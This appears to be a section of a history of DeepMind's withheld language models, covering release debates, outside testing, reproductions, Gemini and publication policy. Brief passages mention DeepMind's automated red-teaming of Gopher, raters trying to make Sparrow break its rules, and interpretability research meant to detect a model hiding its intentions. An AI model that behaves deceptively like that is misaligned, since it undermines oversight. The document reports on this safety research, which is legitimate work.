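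Hassabis gave another interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2023, which the Swiss newspaper NZZ published on 6 February (Fulterer 2023, *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*). He said users' reactions to ChatGPT had surprised him, since Google and DeepMind had been researching similar systems but had not released them. He thought false answers mattered little in a chatbot meant for entertainment, but asked how many mistakes anyone would accept in medical advice. He said an error rate of zero would be very hard to reach because nobody can test a learning system completely. DeepMind was working out what its product needed to do before the public could use it, and might begin with a beta version.

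The interviewer, Fulterer, said that Google and DeepMind had held back their systems because of security concerns. Hassabis did not dispute or repeat this claim, and his reply was about unreliable answers.

In March, Hassabis told Axios (*AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky*) that developers should analyse the benefits and risks before any release, "every time", and use the scientific method to understand a system before letting people have it. He said they could put safeguards "in place beforehand rather than just fixing them after the fact". AlphaFold's code was public, but Hassabis said that open sourcing was not "a panacea". Axios wrote that Sparrow would be released more widely that year, a firmer statement than TIME had reported.

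By this time Google was hurrying to release its own chatbot. Hassabis acknowledged to Axios that "you have to respond to the current dynamics". He had said nothing like this in the earlier interviews, and it is somewhat at odds with his advice to competitors to slow down.

### The case for gradual release

OpenAI argued in 2022 for a different approach, which it called iterative deployment. A developer gives some people access to a system, watches how they use it, fixes problems and then lets in more people. OpenAI had done this with GPT-3 and DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, before it opened ChatGPT to everyone.

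Supporters of gradual release argue that a laboratory can't predict how the public will use a general-purpose system. OpenAI said in March 2022 that its staff had worried about GPT-3 being used for political disinformation, but the misuse they found included spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies. DeepMind's catalogue of harms, by contrast, classed every malicious use of language models as anticipated rather than observed. Supporters also say that people and institutions adjust more easily to a series of small changes than to one large one.

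Hassabis's remark that nobody can test a learning system completely supports OpenAI's side. If he is right, a developer will miss some faults even after years of careful work, and only use will reveal them. The first members of the public to use a system are then guinea pigs no matter when the developer releases it, and waiting helps them only if the developer finds and fixes serious faults in the meantime.

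DeepMind did not answer OpenAI point by point, but its research and public statements suggest some replies. One is that a developer can find many faults without the public. DeepMind's automatic attacks on Gopher had produced thousands of offensive replies before any outsider used it, and researchers already knew that chatbots made up facts. Releasing a system with a known fault exposes millions of people to it and teaches the developer little. But a laboratory may be slow to fix the faults it knows about, as Sparrow's training did nothing to reduce medical and legal advice.

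Another possible reply is that science has its own checks. Ibrahim told TNW (2023) that DeepMind constructed and tested hypotheses and put its results through "the scrutiny of peer review". Peer review is a weak substitute for outside testing when the developer keeps the model. Reviewers can judge an experiment's design, but without the model they can't repeat the experiment or try questions the developers never thought of.

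DeepMind could also say that it did not oppose gradual release, since a private beta is an early stage of one. On that view, the two companies disagreed mainly about how good a system should be before outsiders can use it and how many people should be in the first group. OpenAI went from a limited group of testers to the whole public with ChatGPT, while DeepMind had let no outsiders except paid participants use these four systems. A trial with a few hundred researchers would have been compatible with most of what Hassabis said.

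Another objection to OpenAI's approach is that a release affects other companies as well as users. Mallaby wrote that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Axios reported that by the following March, Microsoft, Google, Baidu and Snapchat had all announced or released chatbots, and that Snapchat had apologised in advance for its chatbot's faults. So even if each step by OpenAI is small, it can push competitors into larger ones, leaving everyone less time to apply what they have learned. ChatGPT may not have been a very deliberate step either. According to the *Book review*, OpenAI released it rather hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. DeepMind could not prevent any of this by holding back its own models, because a release by any one company was enough to prompt the others.

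Much of the disagreement is about how bad the worst mistake could be. If a faulty system insults people or gets facts wrong, its developer can take it offline, as Meta did after a few days with Galactica, a model for scientists, and repair it. The developer can then learn from use with fairly little harm, though some people still get hurt. If a system could help someone make a weapon, even one mistake might do unacceptable harm, and its developer would have to find the problem before anyone else did.

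Hassabis's image of dangerous material fits the second kind of system. The faults DeepMind reported in Gopher and Sparrow were mostly of the first kind, and Hassabis told Axios that the generative AI of the time amounted to "somewhat toy demonstrations". His warning therefore makes more sense as advice about later systems. He may have thought the industry should learn careful habits before it needed them.

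### Evidence of other motives

DeepMind's caution may have had reasons other than safety. The Flamingo team called its code and data "proprietary". Google also earned most of its money from search advertising, and a chatbot that answers questions directly could reduce the number of searches. Axios asked Hassabis whether Google had waited out of fear for its search engine. He said it was not a question of fear: "it's about being responsible."

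DeepMind also had a reputation to protect. In 2017, according to IoT World Today's *AI Summit 2022*, Britain's data protection regulator found that a London hospital trust had broken the law in its work with DeepMind. The regulator held the trust responsible for sending the company patients' data, but the case linked DeepMind to a privacy scandal. At a conference in London in 2022, Colin Murdoch, DeepMind's chief business officer, argued that deploying AI responsibly was too important to rush. His caution may have come from concern for the public, the memory of the hospital case, or both.

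Language models may also have mattered less to DeepMind than to OpenAI, which would have given DeepMind less reason to turn them into products, whatever it thought about the risks. The publisher's description of Mallaby's book says that DeepMind never saw them as the one path to artificial general intelligence, and that ChatGPT took it by surprise. Hassabis told Fulterer that as a researcher he had been a little disappointed by how inelegant the solution was, since it relied so heavily on more computing power and data.

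At the Council on Foreign Relations launch of his book (*CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*), Mallaby said that DeepMind had not really worried about OpenAI until ChatGPT appeared. Hassabis then told him, "this is war". Mallaby placed this remark right after ChatGPT went viral, while the *Book review* dates a very similar one to five months after the release. DeepMind was therefore under little pressure to release Gopher, Chinchilla, Flamingo and Sparrow when it withheld them. Caution required little sacrifice at the time, so it is hard to tell how strongly DeepMind's leaders felt about safety.

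Neither profit nor safety alone explains DeepMind's behaviour. TIME treated the Chinchilla paper as a sign that DeepMind was not immune to competitive pressure, but the paper gave competitors a better way to train their models, which a company that cared only about profit would probably have kept secret. DeepMind also did not offer outside researchers access to its models, although a company that cared only about safety could have let a few trusted outsiders test them for faults. Nothing Hassabis, Ibrahim or Irving said in public shows how much weight each motive had.

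## What outsiders could check, rebuild and reuse

Researchers outside Alphabet had only DeepMind's papers to work from. They could redo some of the calculations, which is how Besiroglu and colleagues found the mistake in Chinchilla's training formula. Because they could not query any of the four systems, they mostly had to take the test scores on trust.

### Stanford's tests

A Stanford team ran into this problem in 2022 when it set out to test the leading language models under equal conditions. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), usually called HELM, tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 42 tasks, including answering questions, summarising news and recognising toxic comments.

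Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9 per cent of HELM's 16 core tasks, and developers had used different prompts. Changing the prompt alone could raise one model's score on one test from about 30 per cent to 80 per cent. DeepMind had mostly compared Gopher with scores that other developers had published for their own models. Readers therefore could not tell how much of Gopher's lead came from the model and how much from DeepMind's testing methods.

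"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" tested 30 models, none of them from DeepMind. Liang and colleagues wrote that they had no access to Gopher, RETRO or Chinchilla. It is unclear from this whether DeepMind refused access or was never asked. They expected Gopher to be quite accurate but could not confirm it.

Other companies let the team test unreleased models. Anthropic gave access to a 52-billion-parameter model, and Microsoft and Nvidia to the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG. Both ranked near the top for accuracy, but Megatron-Turing NLG's score on a set of questions about stories fell from 72.6 per cent to 38.9 when the testers made small changes to the text, such as adding typing errors.

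Testing Chinchilla would have taken little compute. The Stanford team ran about 591,000 queries on Megatron-Turing NLG, totaling 417 million tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, Chinchilla would have needed about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations to process the same amount of text, or one ten-thousandth of what DeepMind used to train it. DeepMind could have kept the weights private by running the queries on its own machines and sending back the answers, the kind of arrangement Liang and colleagues recommended. Google helped fund HELM, and at least one person at DeepMind knew about the project, since the team thanked DeepMind's Iason Gabriel for comments on the manuscript.

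HELM, by Liang and colleagues, repeated some of the tests that DeepMind had run on Gopher. It found that Meta's OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model, predicted tweets by white Americans better than tweets in African American English (1.51 versus 2.11 bits per byte, where lower is better). DeepMind had found the same kind of gap in Gopher, but nobody could compare the two models under equal conditions. HELM also reported human ratings of how well six models wrote disinformation. It called these results a lower bound on the risk, partly because it had not tested models such as Gopher and PaLM.

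### DeepMind at the closed end of the scale

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) proposed a six-level scale for comparing releases. Irene Solaiman wrote it as a researcher at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download.

| Level | What outsiders get | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No access, though the developer may announce the system | Gopher, Google's Imagen |
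| Gradual or staged | Successive versions over a period of months | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or app where they can try the model | ChatGPT, Midjourney |
| Cloud-based | An interface for their own programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | OPT |
| Fully open | Weights, training data and code | GPT-J, BLOOM |

Of the companies in Solaiman's survey, Google and DeepMind had the most closed systems. Solaiman also found that developers had become less open since GPT-2's staged release in 2019, especially large companies with powerful models.

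The label "fully closed" is accurate for Gopher's weights, but odd for a system described in a paper of more than a hundred pages. Solaiman distinguished between access to a model, material for analysing its risks, and material for building another one. DeepMind gave no access to its models, but published a fair amount about their risks and a great deal about how to build them. Solaiman considered material for building models risky too, because people can adapt it to harmful uses. So a developer that keeps its models closed may still have published some of what makes a release dangerous.

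Readers could check more about Sparrow's behaviour than about the other models', because Glaese and colleagues published conversations with their own grades. Readers who disagreed with a grade could not ask Sparrow a follow-up question, however, and DeepMind does not appear to have released the full set of ratings used to train the reward models.

### A study that needed the weights

An interface would have been enough for HELM, but some research requires access to a model's internal numbers. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, July 2023) looked for the parts of Chinchilla that determine its answers to multiple-choice questions. All seven authors worked at Google DeepMind, which Google had formed that April by merging DeepMind with Google Brain. Earlier studies of this kind had used much smaller models, such as a version of GPT-2 with 117 million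 parameters, about 1/600 as many as Chinchilla.

Each of Chinchilla's 80 layers has 64 attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and one larger block that processes each token separately. That makes 5,200 components. Each one adds its output to a running total, and the model calculates a score for every possible next token from the final total:

scores = W × (sum of all components' outputs) / RMS

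W is a table of weights that converts the total into scores, and RMS measures the typical size of the numbers in the total. Because the total is a sum, the researchers could work out how much each component had added to the score of the right letter. They were interested only in the choice between A, B, C and D, so they subtracted the average over the four letters:

net contribution = contribution to the right letter − average contribution to the four letters

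They averaged this over 128 exam questions. Just 45 components, fewer than 1 per cent, supplied 80 per cent of all the positive contributions.

The researchers tested whether these components caused the answer by running Chinchilla on two questions with different right answers. They copied a component's output from the first run into the second and measured how far the scores moved towards the first question's letter. Copying all 45 outputs at once recovered almost all of the model's performance. One attention head in the 24th layer had a much larger effect than its own contribution to the total would suggest, because it passed information about the right answer to heads in later layers.

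Some of those later heads find the letter next to the right answer and copy it to the output. They seem to find it partly by its position in the list, for example as the third item. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did. The methods worked on a large model, but the researchers did not fully understand the mechanism they found.

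They also tested smaller versions of Chinchilla, which DeepMind had not released either. They scored each version on MMLU both by the answer letter it ranked highest and by the answer text it ranked highest.

| Parameters | Score by letter | Score by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model's letter score slightly understates its knowledge. In a separate test, the models only had to pick the option that contained a given word, and only the largest did better than guessing. Small models may therefore do badly on multiple-choice exams partly because they can't match an answer to its letter. This explains little of the gap on MMLU, though, because scores based on the text of the answers, rather than their letters, also double between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

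Lieberum and colleagues hoped that work like this would eventually help people detect a model that behaves well only to hide its intentions. Outside safety researchers could not study Chinchilla this way, but by July 2023 they could try the same methods on a very similar model.

### Chinchilla's rule in other developers' models

That model was LLaMA, which Meta announced on 24 February 2023, 11 months after the Chinchilla paper. Its largest version has 65 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, the same number that DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

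| | Chinchilla | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 65 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU | 67.5% | 63.4% |
| Natural Questions, after 64 examples | 35.5% | 39.9% |
| PIQA | 81.8% | 82.8% |

LLaMA did slightly better than Chinchilla on most of the common-sense and factual tests that Meta reported, but worse on MMLU. Meta suggested that the MMLU result was lower because its training text included only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while DeepMind and Google had used up to two terabytes of books. If Meta was right, MassiveText gave DeepMind an advantage that a reader of the paper could not easily copy. But Meta had used only publicly available text, so an outside group could come close to Chinchilla's results without MassiveText.

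Meta's researchers cited DeepMind's rule but departed from it for their smaller models. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version on a trillion tokens, about seven times the rule's figure, because they wanted a model that would be cheap to run.

Meta at first gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied, but within about a week someone had posted them online. So less than a year after DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, anyone could download a model about as good as Chinchilla, and neither Meta nor DeepMind could control how people used it.

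The chip maker Cerebras followed DeepMind's rule more exactly. On 28 March 2023, a year after the Chinchilla paper, it released seven models called Cerebras-GPT under a licence that allows commercial use. They range from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and Cerebras trained each on about 20 tokens per parameter from the Pile, a public collection of text.

Cerebras-GPT was mainly valuable for research, because outsiders could download a family of models trained in the proportions DeepMind recommended and study how they changed with size. It was no substitute for Chinchilla. By the rule of thumb, training the largest model took about 2.0 × 10²² operations, roughly a thirtieth of Chinchilla's total. That model scored 69.6 per cent on LAMBADA and 76.6 per cent on PIQA, compared with Chinchilla's 77.4 and 81.8.

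Developers also reused the rules that DeepMind had written for cleaning Gopher's web pages. They didn't need DeepMind's own pages, because they could apply the published thresholds to other copies of the web. Between 2023 and 2024, RefinedWeb, Dolma and FineWeb, three large public collections of web text, all used versions of these rules. A Hugging Face software library includes a tool called the "Gopher quality filter".

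### Rebuilding Flamingo

Flamingo was harder to rebuild because it needed a strong language model and a large collection of web pages with images. Both became available to outsiders in 2023.

| | Flamingo | OpenFlamingo | IDEFICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | DeepMind | Academic researchers and the non-profit LAION | Hugging Face |
| Released or announced | April 2022 | March 2023, improved in June | August 2023 |
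| Months after Flamingo | | 11, then 14 | 16 |
| Largest version | 80 billion parameters | 9 billion | 80 billion |
| Language model inside it | Chinchilla, 70 billion | MPT, 7 billion (LLaMA in the March version) | LLaMA, 65 billion |
| Web pages with images | M3W, 43 million pages | Multimodal C4, 101 million | OBELICS, 141 million |

OpenFlamingo's developers used a public image network and, like DeepMind, added new layers between frozen components. Averaged over seven tasks, their models reached 80 to 89 per cent of the scores of the Flamingo models closest in size. With 32 examples in the prompt, the 9-billion-parameter OpenFlamingo scored 99.5 on captioning photographs, while DeepMind's model of the same size scored 106.3.

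The web pages, which had mattered most in DeepMind's own tests, may explain part of the difference. Multimodal C4 began as a text-only collection. Its creators added the images back and used a program to match each one to a sentence, which could put an image in the wrong place. Hugging Face created OBELICS in June 2023, 14 months after Flamingo, and kept text and images in their original order on the page, as DeepMind had with M3W. OBELICS had 353 million images, nearly twice as many as M3W.

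Hugging Face then trained IDEFICS, partly on OBELICS. The 80-billion-parameter version took 28 days on 512 Nvidia processors. With 32 examples, it matched Flamingo's 57.8 on questions that need outside knowledge, and scored 65.9 to Flamingo's 67.6 on questions about what a picture shows. It also scored higher on photograph captions, 116.6 to 113.8. But its training data included captions from the same source as the test, so Hugging Face warned against a direct comparison. IDEFICS, however, used lower-resolution images than Flamingo.

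With IDEFICS, an outside company reproduced most of Flamingo's performance from the paper, without the weights, code or data. It did not have to train a language model because it used Meta's LLaMA, but LLaMA's licence still applied to that part of IDEFICS and ruled out commercial use. Much of the 16-month delay between the Flamingo paper and IDEFICS came from waiting for a suitable language model and collecting web pages, and the paper's instructions could not shorten either.

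### Sparrow's rules and Claude

No outside group seems to have rebuilt Sparrow, but Anthropic reused some of its rules. On 9 May 2023, seven and a half months after DeepMind announced Sparrow, Anthropic published what it called a constitution, the principles it used to train its chatbot Claude. Colwell's *The Principles Upon Which The Constitution Of Anthropic's Claude Is Built* lists the constitution's main sources as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service, DeepMind's Sparrow rules and Anthropic's own research.

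The principles that Anthropic based on Sparrow's rules cover subjects including stereotypes, medical advice and the chatbot's relationship with the user. Anthropic changed the form of the rules. For example, it turned DeepMind's "Do not build a relationship to the user" into a principle for choosing the response "least intended to build a relationship with the user".

The new wording suits Anthropic's training method, constitutional AI. DeepMind had relied on human judgements. Anthropic instead had a language model compare two answers using a principle picked at random from the list, then trained a reward model on those choices. Anthropic still used human ratings for helpfulness but did not need people to label harmful answers, so it could copy DeepMind's rules from the paper's appendix and use them without DeepMind's ratings.

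Anthropic could not have chosen these rules on evidence that they worked, because Sparrow's training had not reduced stereotypes or medical advice, two of the subjects Anthropic adopted. DeepMind contributed a carefully worded list of things a chatbot should avoid. A competitor could reuse that list with almost no effort, and its users could benefit too.

DeepMind had written that a better set of rules would need input from many kinds of users. Anthropic tried this on a larger scale than DeepMind's focus groups of 44 people. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) came from about 1,000 Americans, who voted on proposed rules for a chatbot and could add their own. Anthropic trained a model on this constitution. On BBQ, the test on which Sparrow's training had increased bias, the model showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's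 own principles.

OpenAI also adopted written rules. In 2024 it described rule-based rewards, a method in which a language model checks an answer against short statements, such as that a refusal contains a brief apology or that it judges the user. A formula combines the results into a reward for reinforcement learning. This resembles the rule model that DeepMind used for Sparrow, with a language model replacing most of the human ratings. The resemblance alone doesn't prove that OpenAI got the idea from DeepMind, since several laboratories were looking for ways to use fewer human ratings.

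Anthropic has since moved away from short lists of rules. It said in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it generally preferred cultivating good judgement and values in a model to teaching it clear rules, though it kept a few absolute prohibitions. Sparrow's irrelevant replies to some health questions are consistent with this preference.

### Researchers who left

DeepMind kept its models' weights private, but researchers who left took their knowledge with them. Arthur Mensch was a lead author of the Chinchilla paper and also worked on Gopher and Flamingo. In April 2023 he co-founded Mistral AI in Paris with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had helped build LLaMA at Meta. That September, Mistral released a 7-billion-parameter model that anyone could download and use commercially. It said very little about the training data, which DeepMind had generally described for its own models.

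Karen Simonyan, who co-wrote the Gopher, Chinchilla and Flamingo papers, co-founded Inflection AI in 2022, the year the Chinchilla paper came out. Jordan Hoffmann, the Chinchilla paper's first author, later joined Inflection. Jack Rae, who led the work on Gopher, went to OpenAI and later returned to Google. Laurent Sifre, another senior author on the Chinchilla paper, co-founded a French company called H in 2024.

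People who left DeepMind for its competitors would have known what papers usually leave out, such as which experiments had failed and how to keep a long training run going. Their contracts presumably stopped them from taking code or weights, but they could still use their experience. This makes it hard to measure the effect of the papers alone, because some knowledge of Chinchilla would have reached competitors within a year or two even if DeepMind had published nothing.

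### How much the papers helped competitors

The proportions of later models give some evidence of who knew Chinchilla's rule. This table lists models with more than 50 billion parameters.

| Model | Developer | Published | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research model | Anthropic | December 2021 | 52 billion | 400 billion | 8 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
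| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 |
| OPT | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | 180 billion | 1.0 |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion | 2.1 |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | August 2022 | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3.1 |
| LLaMA | Meta | February 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 |

Hassabis had said that DeepMind was not the only one to know the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter when it published the Chinchilla paper. PaLM is evidence that the rule was not widely known. Google, DeepMind's sister company, announced PaLM days after the paper, so it had trained the model earlier. Under the rule, PaLM's computing budget would have suited a model of about 145 billion parameters, but Google made it nearly four times that size. Google either didn't know the rule in time or knew it and went ahead anyway.

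Anthropic's model is the best evidence in the table that another developer was also moving toward more training tokens per parameter. Its ratio was well above GPT-3's 1.7, and Anthropic's founders included Jared Kaplan, first author on the paper that set out the old rule. But the company may just have wanted a model that was cheap to run. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, trained GPT-NeoX on about 24 tokens per parameter and released it in February 2022, a month before the Chinchilla paper. The group's borrowed hardware limited the model to 20 billion parameters, so its ratio owed more to a shortage of chips than to any theory.

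There is direct evidence that the paper influenced two of these groups. BigScience, an international project that Hugging Face coordinated, was already training BLOOM when the paper appeared. It was far too late to choose a smaller model, but BigScience responded by training on 25 billion more tokens. Meta trained OPT on one token per parameter and LLaMA on 21, and the LLaMA paper discusses DeepMind's result at the start. Meta trained the LLaMA models between December 2022 and February 2023, the largest in about three weeks. A company with enough chips could therefore have followed the rule well before Meta did.

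In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier of the research organisation Rethink Priorities concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers to build a model like GPT-3. They were held back because they had not realised how useful it would be, or how reliably larger models improve. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier (2022) guessed that GPT-3 had sped up their work by six months, with a 90 per cent range of one to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving, who joined DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that the company had begun scaling up its language models soon after he arrived, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

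The Chinchilla paper could speed up DeepMind's competitors, just as a published result could speed up DeepMind. Cottier judged that the biggest obstacle for smaller groups was access to computing power, followed by a shortage of people who could train large models. Chinchilla's rule directly reduced the first obstacle, and the engineering advice in the Gopher paper helped a little with the second.

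One can estimate the most that the rule was worth to a competitor. *Algorithmic progress in language models* put the saving in computing at a factor of 1.75 for small models and four for very large ones. If a laboratory's computing budget grows by a factor of g each year, a saving by a factor of s is worth

months gained = 12 × ln(s) / ln(g)

Budgets for the largest training runs were roughly quadrupling every year at the time. At that pace, a factor of 1.75 equals about five months of growth, and a factor of four equals a year. A laboratory that would have found the rule itself three months later would have had this advantage for only those three months.

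The main uncertainty is how soon others would have found Chinchilla's rule. *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* uses the term "multiple discovery" for cases in which two groups reach the same result independently, so publishing the result changes less than it seems to. Cottier also suspected that information sometimes leaks between leading laboratories before anyone publishes it, which could have happened with this rule too.

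OpenAI's records might show how the Chinchilla paper affected GPT-4. The company finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, five months after the paper appeared, and must have chosen the model's size before that. It may have worked out the new rule for balancing model size and training data itself, read it in DeepMind's paper early enough to use it, or changed its plans partway through. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the number of parameters or training tokens, so outsiders can't calculate whether the model followed the rule.

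## How the practice ended and what replaced it

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Just over a year later, people in more than 170 countries could use Gemini, a language model from Google DeepMind, through a Google chatbot. DeepMind never released its four earlier systems to the public, although Google used one of them internally.

### Sparrow's beta and Google's Bard

In early 2023, DeepMind was only considering a private beta of Sparrow for that year, according to The Independent's *DeepMind’s AI chatbot can do things that ChatGPT cannot, CEO claims*. DeepMind does not appear to have announced one. Nobody outside the company seems to have described using Sparrow, apart from the paid participants who rated its answers and tried to make it break its rules. A *Book review* of Mallaby's history of DeepMind, on the Substack site AI Book Review, lists Sparrow and Bard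 as early responses to ChatGPT that were "shelved or off-target". "Shelved" presumably refers to Sparrow, since Bard was released to the public. But Sparrow can't have begun as a response to ChatGPT, because DeepMind announced it two months before ChatGPT came out.

Google's chatbot Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA, one of the models Google had kept internal. Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, gave it to a group of "trusted testers", and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. The testing was a limited trial of the kind Hassabis had in mind, but it used a different chatbot and lasted only about six weeks.

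Google's first advertisement for Bard showed it making a factual mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. DeepMind's papers on Gopher and Sparrow had described the same kind of confident error. Bard also seldom showed its sources at first, although TIME had reported that Sparrow was delayed for work on that feature.

A *Book review* on the blog Millicosm, which is more opinionated than the other sources, argues that Google took too long to respond to ChatGPT, at about three months, and then released an unreliable product too soon. Google could hardly have fixed one of these problems without making the other worse. A longer trial might have caught more of Bard's errors, but it would have left ChatGPT without a public competitor for longer.

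### One laboratory instead of two

On 20 April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind, and put Hassabis in charge. Around that time, Hassabis told Mallaby that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn", according to the LessWrong *Book review*.

Hassabis later explained the merger in an interview for Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), saying that even Google did not have enough computing power for two leading projects and that the company wanted all its talent working on one model, Gemini. The history of the two laboratories supports him. Google Brain and DeepMind had each trained their own large language models, and Google trained PaLM with a ratio of model size to training data that DeepMind's Chinchilla team had just shown to be wasteful. The Millicosm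 reviewer gives more weight to departures from Google Brain, including those of the Transformer's inventors. Both accounts may be right, since a company short of researchers has even more reason to avoid duplicating work.

The merger also changed the laboratory's purpose. Hassabis told Fortune that Google DeepMind was the "engine room" of Google, supplying models for Search, YouTube and Chrome. He said he was "very proud" of building a "shipping culture", which he described as taking calculated risks and "shipping things fast", but added that the laboratory was still thoughtful and rigorous about what it released. That caution was consistent with his advice in 2022 against moving fast and breaking things, but shipping fast was a change for a laboratory that had not released Gopher or Chinchilla.

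Google reorganised again a year after the merger. In April 2024, its chief executive, Pichai, told staff in *Building for our AI future* that the changes, which covered models, research and responsible AI, would help the company "work better and faster".

### Flamingo on YouTube

Flamingo is the only one of the four systems that Google is known to have used in a product. In May 2023, a month after the merger, Google DeepMind announced that Flamingo was writing descriptions of YouTube Shorts from their opening frames. People who upload Shorts often leave out a useful title or description, so searches miss the videos. YouTube stored Flamingo's description with each video and used it to match videos to searches. Colin Murdoch, the laboratory's chief business officer, told The Verge that viewers would not see the descriptions.

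This use was fairly safe because nobody could type a hostile prompt, and a bad description would usually only put a video in the wrong search results. But in Flamingo's model card, DeepMind had limited the model to research and warned against building applications on it without further work on safety and fairness. Google does not appear to have published any such work for YouTube. Alayrac and colleagues had called their study of bias in captions preliminary. If Flamingo described some people's videos less accurately, those videos would have been harder to find, and outsiders had no way to measure this.

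The case also shows that leaving a model unreleased did little to restrict its owner. Thirteen months after announcing Flamingo, Alphabet was using it on one of the world's largest websites, while outside researchers still could not use it.

### What Gemini took from Chinchilla and Flamingo

Google announced Gemini on 6 December 2023 in three sizes, called Ultra, Pro and Nano. It put Pro into Bard the same day and released an API for developers a week later. Subscribers got access to Ultra in February 2024.

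Gemini inherited methods and people from the four earlier systems, but no public evidence suggests that it contains any of their weights. Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author of the Chinchilla paper, and Jean-Baptiste Alayrac, who led the work on Flamingo, helped lead the Gemini project. In their technical report, the Gemini team wrote that they had followed the Chinchilla paper's approach when choosing how much text to use for the largest models. They trained the smaller models on much more text to improve performance for a given running cost, and cited Meta's LLaMA as a precedent.

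The Gemini team also wrote that Flamingo and two Google models, CoCa and PaLI, had inspired the way Gemini takes in images. Like Flamingo, Gemini accepts text mixed with pictures and video. But its developers trained it on text, images, audio and video together from the beginning, whereas Alayrac and colleagues built Flamingo on a finished language model and had to preserve that model's abilities.

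Sparrow's influence is harder to establish. The Gemini team listed about 20 types of harm, including hate speech and medical advice, and collected questions likely to provoke them, including some written by language models. The list resembles Sparrow's rules, and the questions resemble DeepMind's automatic attacks on Gopher. But the team used a version of Anthropic's constitutional AI for part of the safety training, with Google's content policies as the written principles. By then several companies were using similar methods.

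Google disclosed much less about Gemini than DeepMind had about Chinchilla.

| | Chinchilla | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | March 2022 | December 2023 |
| Parameters | 70 billion | Not disclosed |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | Not disclosed |
| Layers and dimensions | Listed in full | Not disclosed |
| Training data | Share of each source | General description |
| MMLU, with five solved examples | 67.6% | 83.7% |
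| Use by outsiders | None | Subscribers, from February 2024 |

DeepMind had published its methods and kept its models, and Google now sold the models and kept most of the methods. (Nano was a partial exception. Google gave the sizes of its two versions, 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters.)

Outsiders could no longer copy the model from the paper, but they could now test it, which nobody outside Alphabet could ever do with Gopher. Google's headline MMLU score for Ultra was 90.0 per cent, just above the 89.8 per cent that the exam's creators had estimated for experts. To get it, Google had Ultra work through each question 32 times. With five solved examples, the method DeepMind had used for Gopher and Chinchilla, Ultra scored below GPT-4's 86.4 per cent. Within two weeks of the launch, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and BerriAI had tested Gemini Pro and found it slightly less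 accurate than OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, although it was ahead in Google's own figures.

The order in which models and their documentation came out also changed. DeepMind had published model cards for models that nobody outside the company could use. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later.

Since February 2024, Google has released the weights of some smaller models, a family called Gemma. The latest, Gemma 4, comes from the same research and training infrastructure as Gemini 3, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*. Pichai and Hassabis told their staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that people had downloaded Gemma models more than 900 million times by August 2026. In 2021, DeepMind had not released even the smallest Gopher model, which had 44 million parameters.

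As a commercial strategy, this worked for a while. Mallaby told Axios he was surprised that Google and Hassabis "counterpunched so effectively" (*How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, 2026). He thought people had overlooked Hassabis's competitive side, which included selling video games before he founded DeepMind. Gemini 3 beat its rivals in late 2025 and prompted OpenAI to declare an internal emergency. Google then fell behind again, and its next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed release dates in June and July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported.

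### Stricter rules for papers

In February 2025 Hassabis told Axios that Google had "published almost all of our innovations" and that doing so "makes progress go faster" (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*). Seven weeks later the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025).

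Under the new rules, "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes part of the newspaper's report, in which a current researcher says of the work that introduced the Transformer, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

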